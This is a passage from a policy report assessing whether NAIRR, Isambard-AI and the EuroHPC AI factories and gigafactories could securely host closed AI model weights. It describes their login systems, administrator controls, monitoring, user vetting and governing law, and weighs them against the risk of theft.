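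San Diego and TACC also contribute machines of their own to NAIRR, so they will help to write rules that they must follow themselves. They know which requirements are practical on a busy research computer, but they also have a reason to avoid expensive ones. The restriction on hardware would not stop either institution from hosting weights as an ordinary provider, on a machine that it funded in some other way.

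### What Congress might change

NAIRR has no permanent basis in law, and bills in both chambers of Congress would give it one. The U.S. Senate's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), known as the CREATE AI Act, would direct NSF to establish NAIRR within a year. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the bill in April 2026.

The bill is stricter than current practice about foreign governments. It would bar anyone employed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or authorised to act for one of them. The four countries come from a list in US defence law. NSF's director would have to ensure that users meet this condition, a duty that now rests mainly with project leads. The test is whom a person works for, so a Chinese citizen employed by an American university would remain eligible.

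The Senate bill would also require NAIRR to follow a January 2021 presidential memorandum on research security. The Program Management Office would have to appoint someone to oversee this, as would any outside organisation that took over its tasks, presumably including the Operations Center. Depositors would then have someone to contact about a suspicious user.

The bill sets no cybersecurity standard for the machines and does not require encryption, limits on outgoing data, checks on administrators or prompt notice of a theft. NSF could add such rules under its general power to set policies. The bill also does not provide for secret models, and it would have NSF encourage researchers to open-source the software they develop on NAIRR.

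The House Science Committee approved the House version of the CREATE AI Act 29–0 in June 2026, after adding a requirement that NAIRR's resources work together. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) listed that vote as the latest action at the start of September. Bills not passed by the end of this Congress in early January 2027 will lapse. Congress could also legislate on NAIRR through the U.S. House's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June with sections on NAIRR and research security.

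### Who could accept the risk of a deposit?

No controls can rule out theft of the weights, so someone has to decide whether the research is worth the remaining risk. No public NAIRR document gives anyone the authority to make that decision for the whole programme.

The Program Management Office comes closest, because it sets policy and supervises the Operations Center. It also belongs to NSF, which funds many of the machines and could attach conditions to that funding. But the office does not run those machines, and NSF lacks that power over a DOE laboratory or Microsoft's cloud. The Steering Committee advises and reviews. The Operations Center could define the requirements for a safe host, but it would not control the daily work of the host's administrators.

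The remaining option is a deposit with an individual provider. A deposit needs only one machine, so a university could arrange it with the developer and ask NSF for consent. NAIRR would then publicise the opportunity and review the proposals. The host should not rely only on NAIRR's shared login, because a flaw in the portal could expose the model to accounts from across the federation.

A university can accept the risk of its own losses, but most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. If thieves used it to attack hospitals or banks, neither the university nor its insurer could pay for all the damage. This is a strong reason for a federal official to share in the decision to accept that risk, as happens with an Authorization to Operate. Officials usually grant these authorizations for systems that hold government information, and none seems to have covered a private company's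 model on a university computer.

A DOE laboratory would be an easier place to start, because its contract already ties it to a federal department with rules on who may use its machines. Its officials would still need a reason to take on a risk the developer now bears.

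## How is Isambard-AI secured, and who may use it?

One organisation, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), part of the University of Bristol, runs Isambard-AI. A developer would therefore have one set of controls to assess, and BriCS has published a good deal about them. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how users and administrators reach the machine and how the centre watches for attacks. Most of its authors work at BriCS.

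When they wrote, only phase 1 was in service, with 168 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. Phase 2 has since added 5,280. BriCS explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the two phases are physically separate machines with separate storage. They share a login system. There seems to be no equally detailed public account of phase 2's security.

### The four domains

Alam and colleagues used the zones from NIST's guide to research supercomputers and added a security zone. They spread these zones over four domains, each with its own networks.

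| Domain | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Front Door Services | Public cloud | Checks identities, issues temporary credentials, hosts the project portal |
| Sitewide Services | A data centre in the building next to the supercomputer | Relays logins, collects logs, carries administrators' connections |
| Modular Data Centres | Container-like units in a compound outside | House the supercomputers and their storage |
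| Security Services | A separate public cloud account | Searches the logs for attacks, tracks outdated software |

An attacker who took over the portal would still be on a different network from the supercomputer. However, Front Door Services also issues the credentials that the other domains accept for both users and administrators, so a break-in there could be serious. The design also relies on outside companies, including Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Tailscale, for parts of its access control, so a depositor would have to trust them too.

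### From an invitation to a running job

Only the leader of a project on Isambard-AI can invite users to it. If a chemist at a British university wants to add a doctoral student to a project she leads, she enters his university email address in the portal, which sends him an invitation. He logs in through MyAccessID, a service from GÉANT, the organisation that links Europe's national research networks. MyAccessID sends him to his university's login page, and BriCS never handles his password. Without the invitation, his registration would fail even with a valid university account. The portal gives him the researcher role, which lets him use the project's computing time but not invite anyone else.

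To connect, he runs a program called Clifton on his laptop. It opens a browser window where he logs in again, and the portal looks up his projects. BriCS then issues him a certificate for SSH, the standard way to open a command line on a remote computer. According to BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*, the certificate is valid for 12 hours. Someone who stole both the certificate and his private key could use his account until the certificate expired, whereas a stolen password might work for months.

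His laptop connects to a login node through a *bastion*, a stripped-down server that only relays SSH connections. From the login node he submits his job to the scheduler. He has a different username for each project, and access to one project does not give access to another. He cannot run commands with administrator rights or see other people's jobs. If he leaves the university, his login stops working.

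Alam and colleagues describe multifactor login as part of the design, but BriCS states in its *Acceptable Use Policy* only that users may have to set it up in addition to their university login. A depositor would want to know which users have set it up. Company staff and civil servants, whose employers are generally outside MyAccessID, use accounts that BriCS manages.

AI agents already use the machine under researchers' accounts. BriCS offers instructions that help coding agents such as Claude use Isambard, and it holds the human user responsible for whatever runs. It also forbids both users and AI agents to keep a session open past the 12-hour limit. That rule is reasonable for a coding assistant, but a host that held a model with its safeguards removed would also need technical barriers.

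Less is public about what data can leave the machine. Users copy files in and out with standard transfer programs, and BriCS's advice on Hugging Face's download limits shows that they can reach at least some outside websites. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* allow it to stop or slow any transfer to protect the system or other users' work. The university has not said publicly whether it also permanently caps outgoing data.

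### How administrators get in

An engineer who maintains Isambard-AI logs in with an administrator account that is separate from her university account. Amazon's identity service, rather than MyAccessID, checks this account. At least one person confirms her identity during registration. To log in, she also needs a hardware key, a small device that proves she is holding it. BriCS gives each new engineer two keys, one as a backup, according to the Isambard Team's *New Starter Guide*.

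After an administrator logs in, Front Door Services issues a temporary credential for a particular role. The administrator uses it to join a private network that ordinary users cannot reach, then passes through a bastion reserved for administrators. The supercomputer's management system has its own list of permissions. No administrator has full rights over every service, and BriCS adds and removes administrators' access as they move between projects.

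Alam and colleagues expected about 20 people in this group, all of them BriCS staff. Phase 2 has 31 times as many chips as phase 1, and the current number of administrators is not public. Even 20 would be a large share of the few dozen people whom some of RAND's experts would allow to access the weights.

Role limits reduce what one stolen administrator account can do, but they do not hide users' files from the staff who manage storage. If someone leaves a project without unlocking their files, the project leader can ask BriCS to change the permissions or the owner. So some administrators can give other people access to users' files. BriCS refuses to copy or move users' data because its privacy policy forbids this, but administrators may still be technically able to do it. The public documents do not mention two-person approval for such operations or background checks on administrators, though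 BriCS may have both.

### Monitoring and the "kill switch"

The University of Bristol's central IT department forwards logs from the bastions, login nodes and other equipment to NCC Group, a British security company, which monitors them 24 hours a day. NCC Group receives a limited selection of data agreed with the university's security team, so it may be good at spotting an unusual login but much less able to recognise when an approved user copies a file they shouldn't.

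If something looks wrong, people outside the Isambard team can use a "kill switch" to cut off one user's connection or, in an extreme case, shut down the bastions and block everyone. They can also use another switch to close the administrators' network. Outside control is useful if the suspect is an administrator, because the suspect's own team cannot prevent the shutdown.

The switches that Alam and colleagues describe close incoming connections. It is unclear whether they would also stop a running job from sending data out, though the *Access Terms* allow the university to halt any program. The transfer might also be too fast to stop. *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity* (Williams and Alam, 2024) reports that in April 2024 the machine had two 10 Gb/s connections through the university's network, and that the team planned two direct 100 Gb/s connections. At the full planned speed, copying out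 the one-terabyte example model would take 40 seconds, probably too little time for anyone to use the switches.

### What remained unfinished in 2024

Alam and colleagues listed encryption and multi-tenancy on the supercomputer itself as work in progress. Logins and administration already used encrypted connections. Research centres have been slower to encrypt the fast networks and shared file systems inside their machines because they worry about performance and compatibility. Bare-metal jobs also make it harder to keep users apart.

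The 2023 contract for Isambard-AI required support for multi-tenancy, according to Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. *AIRRPORT* (Alam, 2026) includes a diagram of the machine's software with a layer called "multitenancy and isolation", but does not explain how it works. The separation of users may have improved greatly since 2024, or the label may cover little more than the usernames and hidden jobs described above. BriCS does not appear to have announced that the encryption work is complete.

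The team also planned an independent assessment against the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote for organisations that provide vital services. BriCS was aiming for the framework's "baseline" profile and then certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The DRI Cybersecurity Workshop's *NCSC CAF Experiences* (July 2025) listed Isambard-AI and NCC Group in a session on using the framework, so some work had evidently been done. Neither an assessment result nor an ISO 27001 certificate seems to be public, but centres often keep such results private, so this does not show that BriCS failed or skipped the assessment.

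Even a pass would be hard for outsiders to interpret. The Government Security Group based the government's versions of the profiles on the attacks most likely to do serious damage to public bodies, but according to its *Introduction to the CAF*, only people with an account can read them. Crooks and Hamilton (2026) add in *NFCS Cybersecurity Roadmap Development* that the framework assesses a single organisation, while several will jointly run Britain's planned federation of research computers. They suggest that research computing may need its own profile, and report that one funding call has already asked for the "enhanced" profile.

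A baseline pass would be good evidence that BriCS manages its security competently, but it would not show that the machine reaches RAND's SL3, because the framework does not cover whether a dishonest insider could copy particular files. A developer would need the full report and permission to run its own tests.

### Who gets time on Isambard-AI

BriCS runs Isambard-AI but does not choose its main users. BriCS's *Applying for Access* directs most applicants to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, and to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The table shows the access routes as of late 2026.

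| Route | Who can lead a project | Largest grant | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK-based researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | 10,000 GPU hours over three months | One member of the UKRI and government team |
| Rapid Access | UK-registered small and medium-sized firms | 20,000 GPU hours over three months | UKRI, as applications arrive |
| AI Open Access | UK-based researchers and AI developers in priority fields | 1.4 million GPU hours over six or 12 months | Other applicants, after an eligibility check |
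| Sovereign AI | Promising British AI start-ups | 1 million GPU hours | The government's Sovereign AI programme |
| University of Bristol | The university's permanent academic staff | 4,000 GPU hours at first, with top-ups available | A university committee |

BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* gives the limits for the three UKRI routes, and the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* gives the Sovereign AI figure. The university's own share is 5% of the machine (Williams, 2025, *The Isambards*).

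The Gateway route has the lightest review. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a member of the delivery team considers whether the project uses AI in a new way, whether its results will be useful and whether it supports government priorities. If demand is too high, UKRI chooses partly by lottery and gives priority to newcomers. Applicants also fill in a form on their organisation and its compliance with the rules, which does not count towards the score. Neither the form nor the criteria appear to include a separate review of how dangerous an experiment might be.

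This is a reasonable way to give newcomers a small amount of computing time, but a small grant can still support serious work on a large model. Four Isambard-AI nodes, with four GPUs each, could probably run the one-terabyte example model, and a Gateway grant would cover 26 days of their use. A programme that held closed weights would have to base its checks on what the researchers could do with the model, whatever the size of the grant.

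AI Open Access applicants face a harder scientific test, because each scores up to five of the others' proposals. The criteria in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* include ambition, need for the machine and responsible research. This peer review could be awkward for a team looking for faults in a developer's model, since other applicants would read its plans. The listed priority fields include fusion, medicine and quantum technology, but not AI safety. A safety team could still apply under the broad heading of "AI for scientific discovery", but a deposit of model weights would probably need a separate route.

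At the University of Bristol, staff first complete an online compliance form. A green result lets the application proceed, while a red one requires a detailed assessment by the compliance team. The university also asks for a form listing the project team, and its committee usually decides within a week. Visiting academics and students cannot lead projects but can join them.

Most UKRI applicants use AIRRPortal, a website that handles projects from application to final accounts. Alam's *AIRRPORT* describes how the body that awards computing time and the centre that runs the machine both check compliance and how records are kept for later audits. The public material does not explain what these checks involve. After approval, AIRRPortal creates accounts, storage and permissions within seconds, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*.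 Any slower check on a researcher would therefore have to happen before approval.

### Trusted research, export control and sanctions

UKRI applies its Trusted Research and Innovation principles to AIRR projects. The principles set out how organisations should examine their partners, particularly foreign ones, so that research can be "as open as possible, and as secure as necessary". UKRI expects the organisations it funds to adopt the principles and to be able to show what controls they have, according to the *Trusted Research & Innovation Attachment* (2023) from the Medical Research Council, which is part of UKRI.

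UKRI's *Trusted research and innovation* describes extra checks for projects in sensitive areas. It also explains that many foreign students and researchers need a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme if their subject could contribute to advanced weapons. British researchers do not need one, and whether others do depends on their nationality and subject, so the scheme does not check everyone with an Isambard account.

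The *Access Terms* leave most of the remaining duties to the user's institution, which is "wholly responsible" for compliance with British and American export controls, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 and the Trusted Research principles. This responsibility covers the project's results and everyone who gets access through it. If export rules applied to a set of weights, the chemist's university would have to make sure that her student could lawfully use them and did not use them from a country where access was illegal. Projects may send and receive data only from approved locations.

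The *Access Terms* warn that special British regulations control use by nationals of certain countries, but they give no simple list of banned nationalities. They refer to the UK sanctions list, US export controls and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology. A student from an affected country might need legal advice to find out whether he may use the machine.

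Under its *Grant Terms*, the university must also vet partners that help it deliver Isambard-AI and deal with any risks before they start work. But those terms exclude users' individual research projects on the machine. For these, the university relies on what the institutions declare about themselves and their projects.

An institution that accepts liability for its users has more reason to check them than a project leader acting alone, but its checks are no more likely than NAIRR's to reveal a bribe. The published AIRR rules do not describe background checks for ordinary users, although Williams and Alam included vetting for project leaders and their teams in a 2024 proposal for the programme. Any organisation hosting closed weights would have to add its own vetting, as it would on NAIRR's machines.

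### Why the machine stops at OFFICIAL

The British government classifies its information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. Most government work is OFFICIAL. OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is a marking within that tier for information that could do more damage if it leaked.

The *Access Terms* forbid any work above OFFICIAL on Isambard-AI. Users may do OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE work only if they add adequate controls themselves, because the facility does not apply them automatically. A government team could encrypt its files and restrict who opens them, but it could not redesign the shared network or choose who administers the storage. BriCS is still developing its services for sensitive data, and the FRIDGE project aims to provide closed workspaces on AIRR machines.

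The ceiling does not formally exclude closed weights, since a company's files have no government classification unless a government gives them one. But it does show that the machine is not meant for information that needs protection from highly capable attackers, because the government reserves SECRET for such information. A developer would worry about the same attackers with its newest model. If officials classified a model's weights, or the results of testing it for weapons-related abilities, as SECRET, the work could not take place on Isambard-AI.

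### What the AI Security Institute uses

The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests leading AI models before and after release, advertises "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of computing in AIRR and a related national supercomputer programme. It has been connected with Isambard-AI from the start. The university's *Grant Terms* put AI safety research first among the machine's purposes and list the institute, under an earlier name, as one of its users.

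Alam and colleagues expected the institute's staff to log in with accounts managed by BriCS, because government bodies were outside MyAccessID. They also cited the institute's work as a reason for meeting the NCSC framework. Williams and Alam's slides list the institute's share alongside those of UKRI, the University of Bristol and the National Composites Centre, whose site houses the machine. BriCS's current application guide does not mention the institute, which makes sense because outsiders cannot apply for its time.

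There seems to be no public document on whether the institute runs its work on the same nodes as everyone else. It could use the general queue with a higher priority, reserve a group of nodes when it needs them, or have a permanent partition. UKRI and the government can pause other projects for urgent national needs, which would free part of the machine for the institute. But pausing projects would not necessarily give the institute its own storage and administrators, or a network that other users cannot reach.

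The institute also reports access to leading models before their release. That could mean querying models on a developer's own computers, so it does not show that any company has placed closed weights in Bristol. If the institute has its own secure partition there, that would be the closest British precedent for depositing closed weights. A developer could ask the institute about this privately, and might get an answer that neither BriCS nor the government would publish.

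### Zenith in Cambridge

The University of Cambridge built Zenith with AMD, Dell and the software company StackHPC. Zenith became available through the Gateway route in October 2026. Gateway applicants choose between Zenith and Isambard-AI, and the grant and review are the same for both.

The findings about Bristol's private networks, hardware keys and NCC Group monitoring cannot be assumed to apply to Cambridge, which has its own administrators and hardware, even though the two machines share an application process. The two sites may share some software, because one of Alam's co-authors worked at StackHPC and BriCS designed its certificate system for use at other AIRR sites. A developer that wanted to deposit weights on Zenith would still have to assess its security from the beginning, including any protection AMD's chips could provide while the model was running.

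## How are the EuroHPC AI factories secured, and who may use them?

One university centre in Bristol runs Isambard-AI and is responsible for its security, whereas the European Union divides this work among several bodies. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys supercomputers with participating countries and owns or co-owns them. A *hosting entity* in each country, usually a national or university computing centre, runs the machine. EuroHPC JU grants part of the computing time, and national bodies grant the rest.

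As with NAIRR, a developer would have to assess each site separately. Unlike NAIRR's Operations Center, however, EuroHPC JU owns hardware, so it has more power to set conditions on how a site runs its machine.

### Who owns, runs and shares out the machines

EuroHPC JU is an EU body in Luxembourg. The European Commission, 35 countries and three private members make up its Governing Board, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025). The board chooses the hosting entities and approves the purchase of machines. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* includes an August 2026 decision on the supplier of LUMI-AI, a new supercomputer for the LUMI site in Finland. The board also approves the projects that receive the largest scientific allocations.

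The hosting entity employs the administrators, controls the building and watches the network, so its staff would have to notice if someone copied a set of weights, even at night. EuroHPC JU can write conditions into its agreement with a host, but it does not run the machine.

According to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, EuroHPC JU manages between 35% and 50% of the time on the machines it bought first, with the higher share on the larger ones. Within that share, companies working on AI can get up to 30% and scientific AI projects up to 25%. On a machine where EuroHPC JU manages half the time, the two AI tracks can therefore use at most 27.5% of the total. The remaining users come through EuroHPC JU's other scientific calls or through national programmes with their own rules. A developer that studied only the AI factory's admission process would miss the rules that govern most of the machine's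 time.

In October 2025 Lemke and Schneider found that the responsibilities of individual consortium members in the AI factories were not yet fully clear. Research institutions alone led the Swedish, Greek and first Polish factories. Slightly more than half of the original 13 had at least one partner from the private sector or with the role of supporting it, often by advising start-ups and smaller firms. A depositor's contract would need to bind the hosting entity itself, because a consortium partner that advises start-ups has no control over the storage.

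The sites may become more alike. In November 2026 the board approved a call for proposals to develop a common software stack for the AI factories. If the stack included shared tools for logging in and separating users, a developer could review those tools once for many sites, but would still have to check each site's buildings and staff.

### Security at LUMI, Leonardo and Cyfronet

In May 2020, attackers used stolen logins to break into supercomputers in several European countries. Operators responded by taking machines offline and tightening access.

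LUMI and Leonardo use different login systems. LUMI adopted MyAccessID, the shared service that Isambard-AI's researchers also use. CINECA, the Italian centre that runs Leonardo in Bologna, introduced its own two-factor login, which gives users a short-lived certificate to connect with. Both systems make a stolen password less useful. A centre that issues its own accounts can decide what proof of identity to require, whereas MyAccessID leaves that decision to the user's institution. Neither system limits what an administrator can read or how much data an approved user can send out.

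Cyfronet, a computing centre at the AGH University in Kraków, hosts another Polish AI factory. In September 2025 the Polish certification body PCBC certified its information security management under ISO 27001 (PCBC, 2025). The certificate covers supercomputing, AI services, data storage, cloud computing and networking at Cyfronet's sites in the city. This breadth is useful because an organisation can certify only a small part of its business and leave out the machines that matter to a customer.

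To get an ISO 27001 certificate, an organisation must identify its risks, choose controls for them and regularly review whether those controls work. The standard includes a reference list of controls, but the organisation decides which ones its risks require. An outside auditor checks that the organisation follows its own system. Cyfronet may not have included the theft of a closed frontier model among its risks, in which case it had no reason to choose controls against such a theft.

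A depositor would learn more from the auditor's latest report and the *statement of applicability* than from the certificate itself. The statement lists the controls an organisation has chosen and its reasons for leaving others out. Cyfronet's certificate expires in December 2027, so a two-year deposit that began in early 2027 would outlast it.

An outside auditor has confirmed that Cyfronet in Kraków manages its security systematically, but the certificate does not describe the controls. BriCS in Bristol has published details of its controls but apparently no certificate. A careful developer would want both a certificate and a description of the controls from either host. Evidence about these two hosts would not help the developer judge Jupiter, which has far more GPUs than most sites and its own administrators in Jülich.

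### How a project gets computing time

EuroHPC JU offers companies three ways into an AI factory and runs a separate track for science.

| Mode | Intended users | Size and length of grant | Time to decide | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Start-ups, smaller firms and new users | Small amounts for one to three months | Two working days | Eligibility and technical check, in order of arrival |
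| Fast Lane | Start-ups and smaller firms familiar with supercomputers | Up to 50,000 GPU hours for one to three months | Four working days | In order of arrival |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | More than 50,000 GPU hours for three, six or 12 months | Ten working days | Panel of experts, with two deadlines a month |
| AI for science | Universities, public bodies and companies in EU research projects | A fixed amount, for six months under the 2025 rules | About a month | Peer review |

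A start-up in Tallinn that wanted to try fine-tuning an open model would fill in an online form, choose one machine and briefly explain why its project fits the call. Under the rules in EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), assessors check whether the company is eligible and the project is technically suitable, but they do not rank applications against each other. If the application passes, staff at the AI factory help the company get started.

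A turnaround of two working days is quick and sensible for a company that brings its own data and an open model, but it leaves very little time to find out who will use the account. It might be long enough to search the company register, but it would not be long enough to check each engineer's past employment.

The largest grant under EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* is enough for serious work on a frontier model. Running the one-terabyte example model continuously for three months on 16 GPUs of the type in Jupiter or Isambard-AI would use about 35,000 GPU-hours. A company could get enough time for this after a four-day assessment.

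A panel of experts evaluates Large Scale applicants, and peer reviewers evaluate scientists. But EuroHPC JU gives priority to winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups, and to research projects that already have EU funding. It admits both without further evaluation because another panel has already judged the quality of their work. That panel would have had no reason to consider whether the team could keep a model's weights secret.

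### What the eligibility tests cover

Eligibility depends mainly on location. An applicant must live, be located or be legally established in an EU country or a country associated with the relevant EU programme. For the older machines, EuroHPC JU lists 44 eligible countries and territories, including Britain, Switzerland, Israel, Türkiye and Tunisia. For machines bought after 2020, the applicant's country must belong to the EU or be associated with Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme, two EU funding schemes. So a company might be eligible for one machine and not for another.

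The United States is not on the list. European researchers could still apply to study an American model, but the developer's engineers might need accounts to install the model, monitor its use and delete it afterwards. The hosting entity would then have to admit them under some other arrangement, perhaps as suppliers.

Company size is the second test. Playground and Fast Lane serve start-ups and small or medium-sized firms. The Dublin subsidiary of a large American developer would be in an eligible country but would fail the size test, because the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm generally counts the parent company's staff as well.

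The published call notices do not describe a separate test of who owns an applicant or any check on the people who will log in. EuroHPC JU's full access policy may contain more, and a hosting entity may run checks when it creates the accounts. The tests in the notices apply to organisations, so, like NAIRR's, they would miss a bribed engineer. They also would not stop a foreign intelligence service from setting up a small company in an eligible country and applying in its name. A host that held closed weights would have to vet both the applicant companies and their individual users.

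### The law behind the AI factories

The programme's legal basis is Regulation 2021/1173, which gave the EuroHPC JU its present form. In 2024, Regulation 2024/1732 added the AI factories to the JU's tasks. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) added the much larger AI gigafactories. It entered into force on 20 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026).

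The 2026 law also rewrote the general rule on the use of EuroHPC supercomputers, most of which must primarily serve publicly funded research and innovation, the public sector, and innovation by smaller firms. A university team with an EU grant to study a closed model's internal computations would easily fit this rule, but a large developer that wanted to sell access to its model from the same machine would not.

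The rule exempts "industrial-grade" supercomputers. The 2021 regulation created this category for companies that need stricter security and confidentiality than scientists do. It is the closest match in EuroHPC's existing law to what a depositor needs. In November 2026 the Governing Board cancelled one tender for such a machine and approved the launch of another. A developer interested in depositing weights could present its requirements before the supplier builds the machine.

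The EU's general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, may also apply to hosting entities. Organisations it covers must manage cyber risks, with senior management responsible for this, and must send a national authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident. The directive covers cloud and data-centre providers, as well as research organisations that aim to exploit their results commercially. Each EU country can decide whether to include universities. Hosts with similar machines may therefore have different duties, depending on their legal form and country.

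Even where NIS2 applies, a developer that deposits weights could not rely on it alone for prompt notice of a theft. The 24-hour deadline is for warning the authority, so the deposit contract would still have to require the host to alert the developer directly.

### What changes with the gigafactories

An AI gigafactory is a facility for developing and running very large AI models, with at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the biggest AI factory. EuroHPC JU plans four medium-sized sites and three large ones, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The medium-sized sites must start with computing power equal to at least 25,000 H100s and grow to 75,000, while the large ones must start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000.

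No gigafactory exists yet. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported that the call opened at the end of July 2026. In October the EU moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December because nobody had submitted a bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Winning consortia will have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to begin operating, so it may not be possible to deposit model weights in a gigafactory before 2028.

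Gigafactories will also be owned differently from AI factories. The 2026 law let the EU either own part of a gigafactory's computers or commit to buying time on them, and EuroHPC JU chose to buy time. It estimates that each site will cost €4–5 billion or more. In the first phase, the EU will contribute at most €100 million to a medium-sized site and €200 million to a large one, and the participating countries must at least match this. Private investors will pay for most of the rest and will own the machines. Public bodies will depend on contracts and legal powers to control a site, without the ownership rights they have at an AI factory.

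Public users will share the gigafactory with commercial customers. EuroHPC JU will buy three layers of service for the public users. The first gives direct (bare-metal) access to the hardware, and the second adds ready-made tools for developing models. The third provides AI models that the gigafactory already hosts, which may be open or commercial. This third layer will initially take half of the public time at medium-sized sites and 40% at large ones.

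Neither NAIRR nor AIRR appears to have a comparable plan for commercial models on its own machines. If a developer supplied a closed model for this layer, its weights might be stored in a gigafactory while public bodies and smaller firms sent it queries. This would require a secure host, but it would not give safety researchers access to the model's activations or let them fine-tune it freely. A gigafactory could conceivably allow such research later, once it had shown that it could protect the weights while serving ordinary queries.

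### The safeguards on strategic assets and autonomy

The gigafactory rules are far stricter about foreign influence than the published rules for AI factories. The law allows the EU to restrict or exclude companies from non-participating countries when their involvement would harm its "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". Under this call, companies from any member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, including the United States, may join a consortium. But European owners must control its coordinator, and the hosting entity must be legally established in an EU country.

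Staff of the coordinator or hosting entity must carry out critical operations, including managing administrators' access, inside the EU. The consortium may not subcontract core technical operations or data processing to companies established outside the EU. Data from the facility's core activities must stay in the EU, under the jurisdiction of an EU country.

Each gigafactory will also have a public governance body, with representatives from the Commission and the countries that fund the site. Its prior approval is needed for any access agreement with a non-EU entity that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests. It will monitor what types of users the site admits and how the operator screens them.

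The operator must screen all users, including those who reach the machine through another company's service. EuroHPC JU lets bidders choose the screening method. Evaluators will score that method under a criterion worth up to 15 points, which also covers user support, cybersecurity and the location of staff. A bidder could therefore lose points for weak screening and make them up elsewhere. For sensitive work, EuroHPC JU asks for stronger physical security and compliance with NIS2 standards, but it does not require a gigafactory to handle classified information.

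In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, European AI Forum had asked EuroHPC JU to reject consortia dominated by large non-European cloud companies and for the sites to reserve capacity for European organisations. EuroHPC JU kept the coordinator under European control but left the sites open to customers from around the world.

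It also made a large exception for *anchor customers*, companies that commit to buying a lot of computing time and so help cover the site's costs. An American cloud company could run its own part of a gigafactory without following most of the rules on European control, although users would still be screened. In *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), Open Future, a European think tank, argues that the likely anchor customers are the same companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. That is a fair criticism of the industrial policy, but the exception may be the easiest way for an American developer to get access to a gigafactory.

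### How the safeguards would affect American weights

If an American developer wanted to deposit a closed model at a gigafactory for European safety researchers, the first question would be whether the public governance body had to approve it. If the developer were given access to the site to install and supervise the model, that could well count as an access agreement with an entity from outside the EU. Approval might not be necessary if the developer only licensed the model to a European institute that ran the project under its own allocation. The law does not define which agreements "might raise concerns", so the operator would be wise to ask before accepting the weights.

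The need for permission would have one advantage, because a gigafactory would have a named public body with the power to refuse a deposit, whereas no one at NAIRR has clear authority to accept the risk of one for the whole programme. But the body's task is to protect the EU's interests, and it might approve a deposit that reduced Europe's dependence on American services without checking whether the host could prevent theft of the weights. The depositor would therefore still need its own security assessment.

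Agreeing who controls the model would be harder. A developer would probably want to hold the encryption keys, receive security alerts and have the power to shut the model down. EuroHPC JU wants European staff to operate the core systems, free from "unauthorised" outside interference. A contract could therefore authorise a few specific powers, such as withdrawing a key, but it would be much harder to justify letting the developer administer the storage or approve every user. The developer would have to trust European administrators or use confidential computing to hide the weights from them.

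Keeping the keys could also create a legal problem. American authorities can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even when the data is stored abroad. If the developer still controlled the deposited copy, American law might therefore apply to weights held in the gigafactory. EuroHPC JU's terms are ambiguous about this. One passage protects data from the laws of "ineligible" foreign countries, which may not cover the United States because American companies are eligible to take part. Other passages aim to keep out the effects of non-EU laws in general. It is also unclear whether a customer's model would count as part of the facility's core data. The parties would need a written answer before the weights arrived.

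The safeguards would help the developer in some ways. Screening all users would make it harder for a rival state to rent part of the same machine, and the public governance body could block a suspicious foreign customer. On-site European staff would be easier to vet than contractors spread across several continents. But these rules deal mostly with foreign companies and governments, and a dishonest administrator with an EU passport could pass every test of nationality and ownership.

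The 2026 law also lets EuroHPC JU's Governing Board set special access rules for the EU's share of computing time when a project concerns security. The board could perhaps use this to restrict a deposited model to a small group of vetted researchers. The law does not define "security" here, and its drafters may have had defence or policing in mind. Their preference for open models is clearer, because the law allows free computing time for European projects that build open frontier models and share them widely.

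An American developer could avoid many of these difficulties by placing the model with an American cloud company that was an anchor customer at the site. The cloud company would operate that part of the machine, and the developer could keep much the same control as in any other commercial data centre. But researchers would then work on a system run by the developer's business partner and lose much of the independence of a public machine.

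## Could the shared tier of these machines hold closed weights?

A developer that wanted to deposit weights before the gigafactories open would have to use a machine that already serves many projects. Such a machine can keep one project's users out of another project's files fairly well. It offers much less protection against its own administrators or an approved researcher who copies files.

### Why supercomputers run jobs on bare metal

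A commercial cloud usually gives each customer a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. A program called a *hypervisor* keeps the virtual machines apart, so a customer who takes full control of one must still get past the hypervisor to reach another. Research supercomputers mostly run without a hypervisor because large jobs are very sensitive to delay. When a thousand GPUs train a model together, they constantly exchange results, and all of them have to wait for the slowest.

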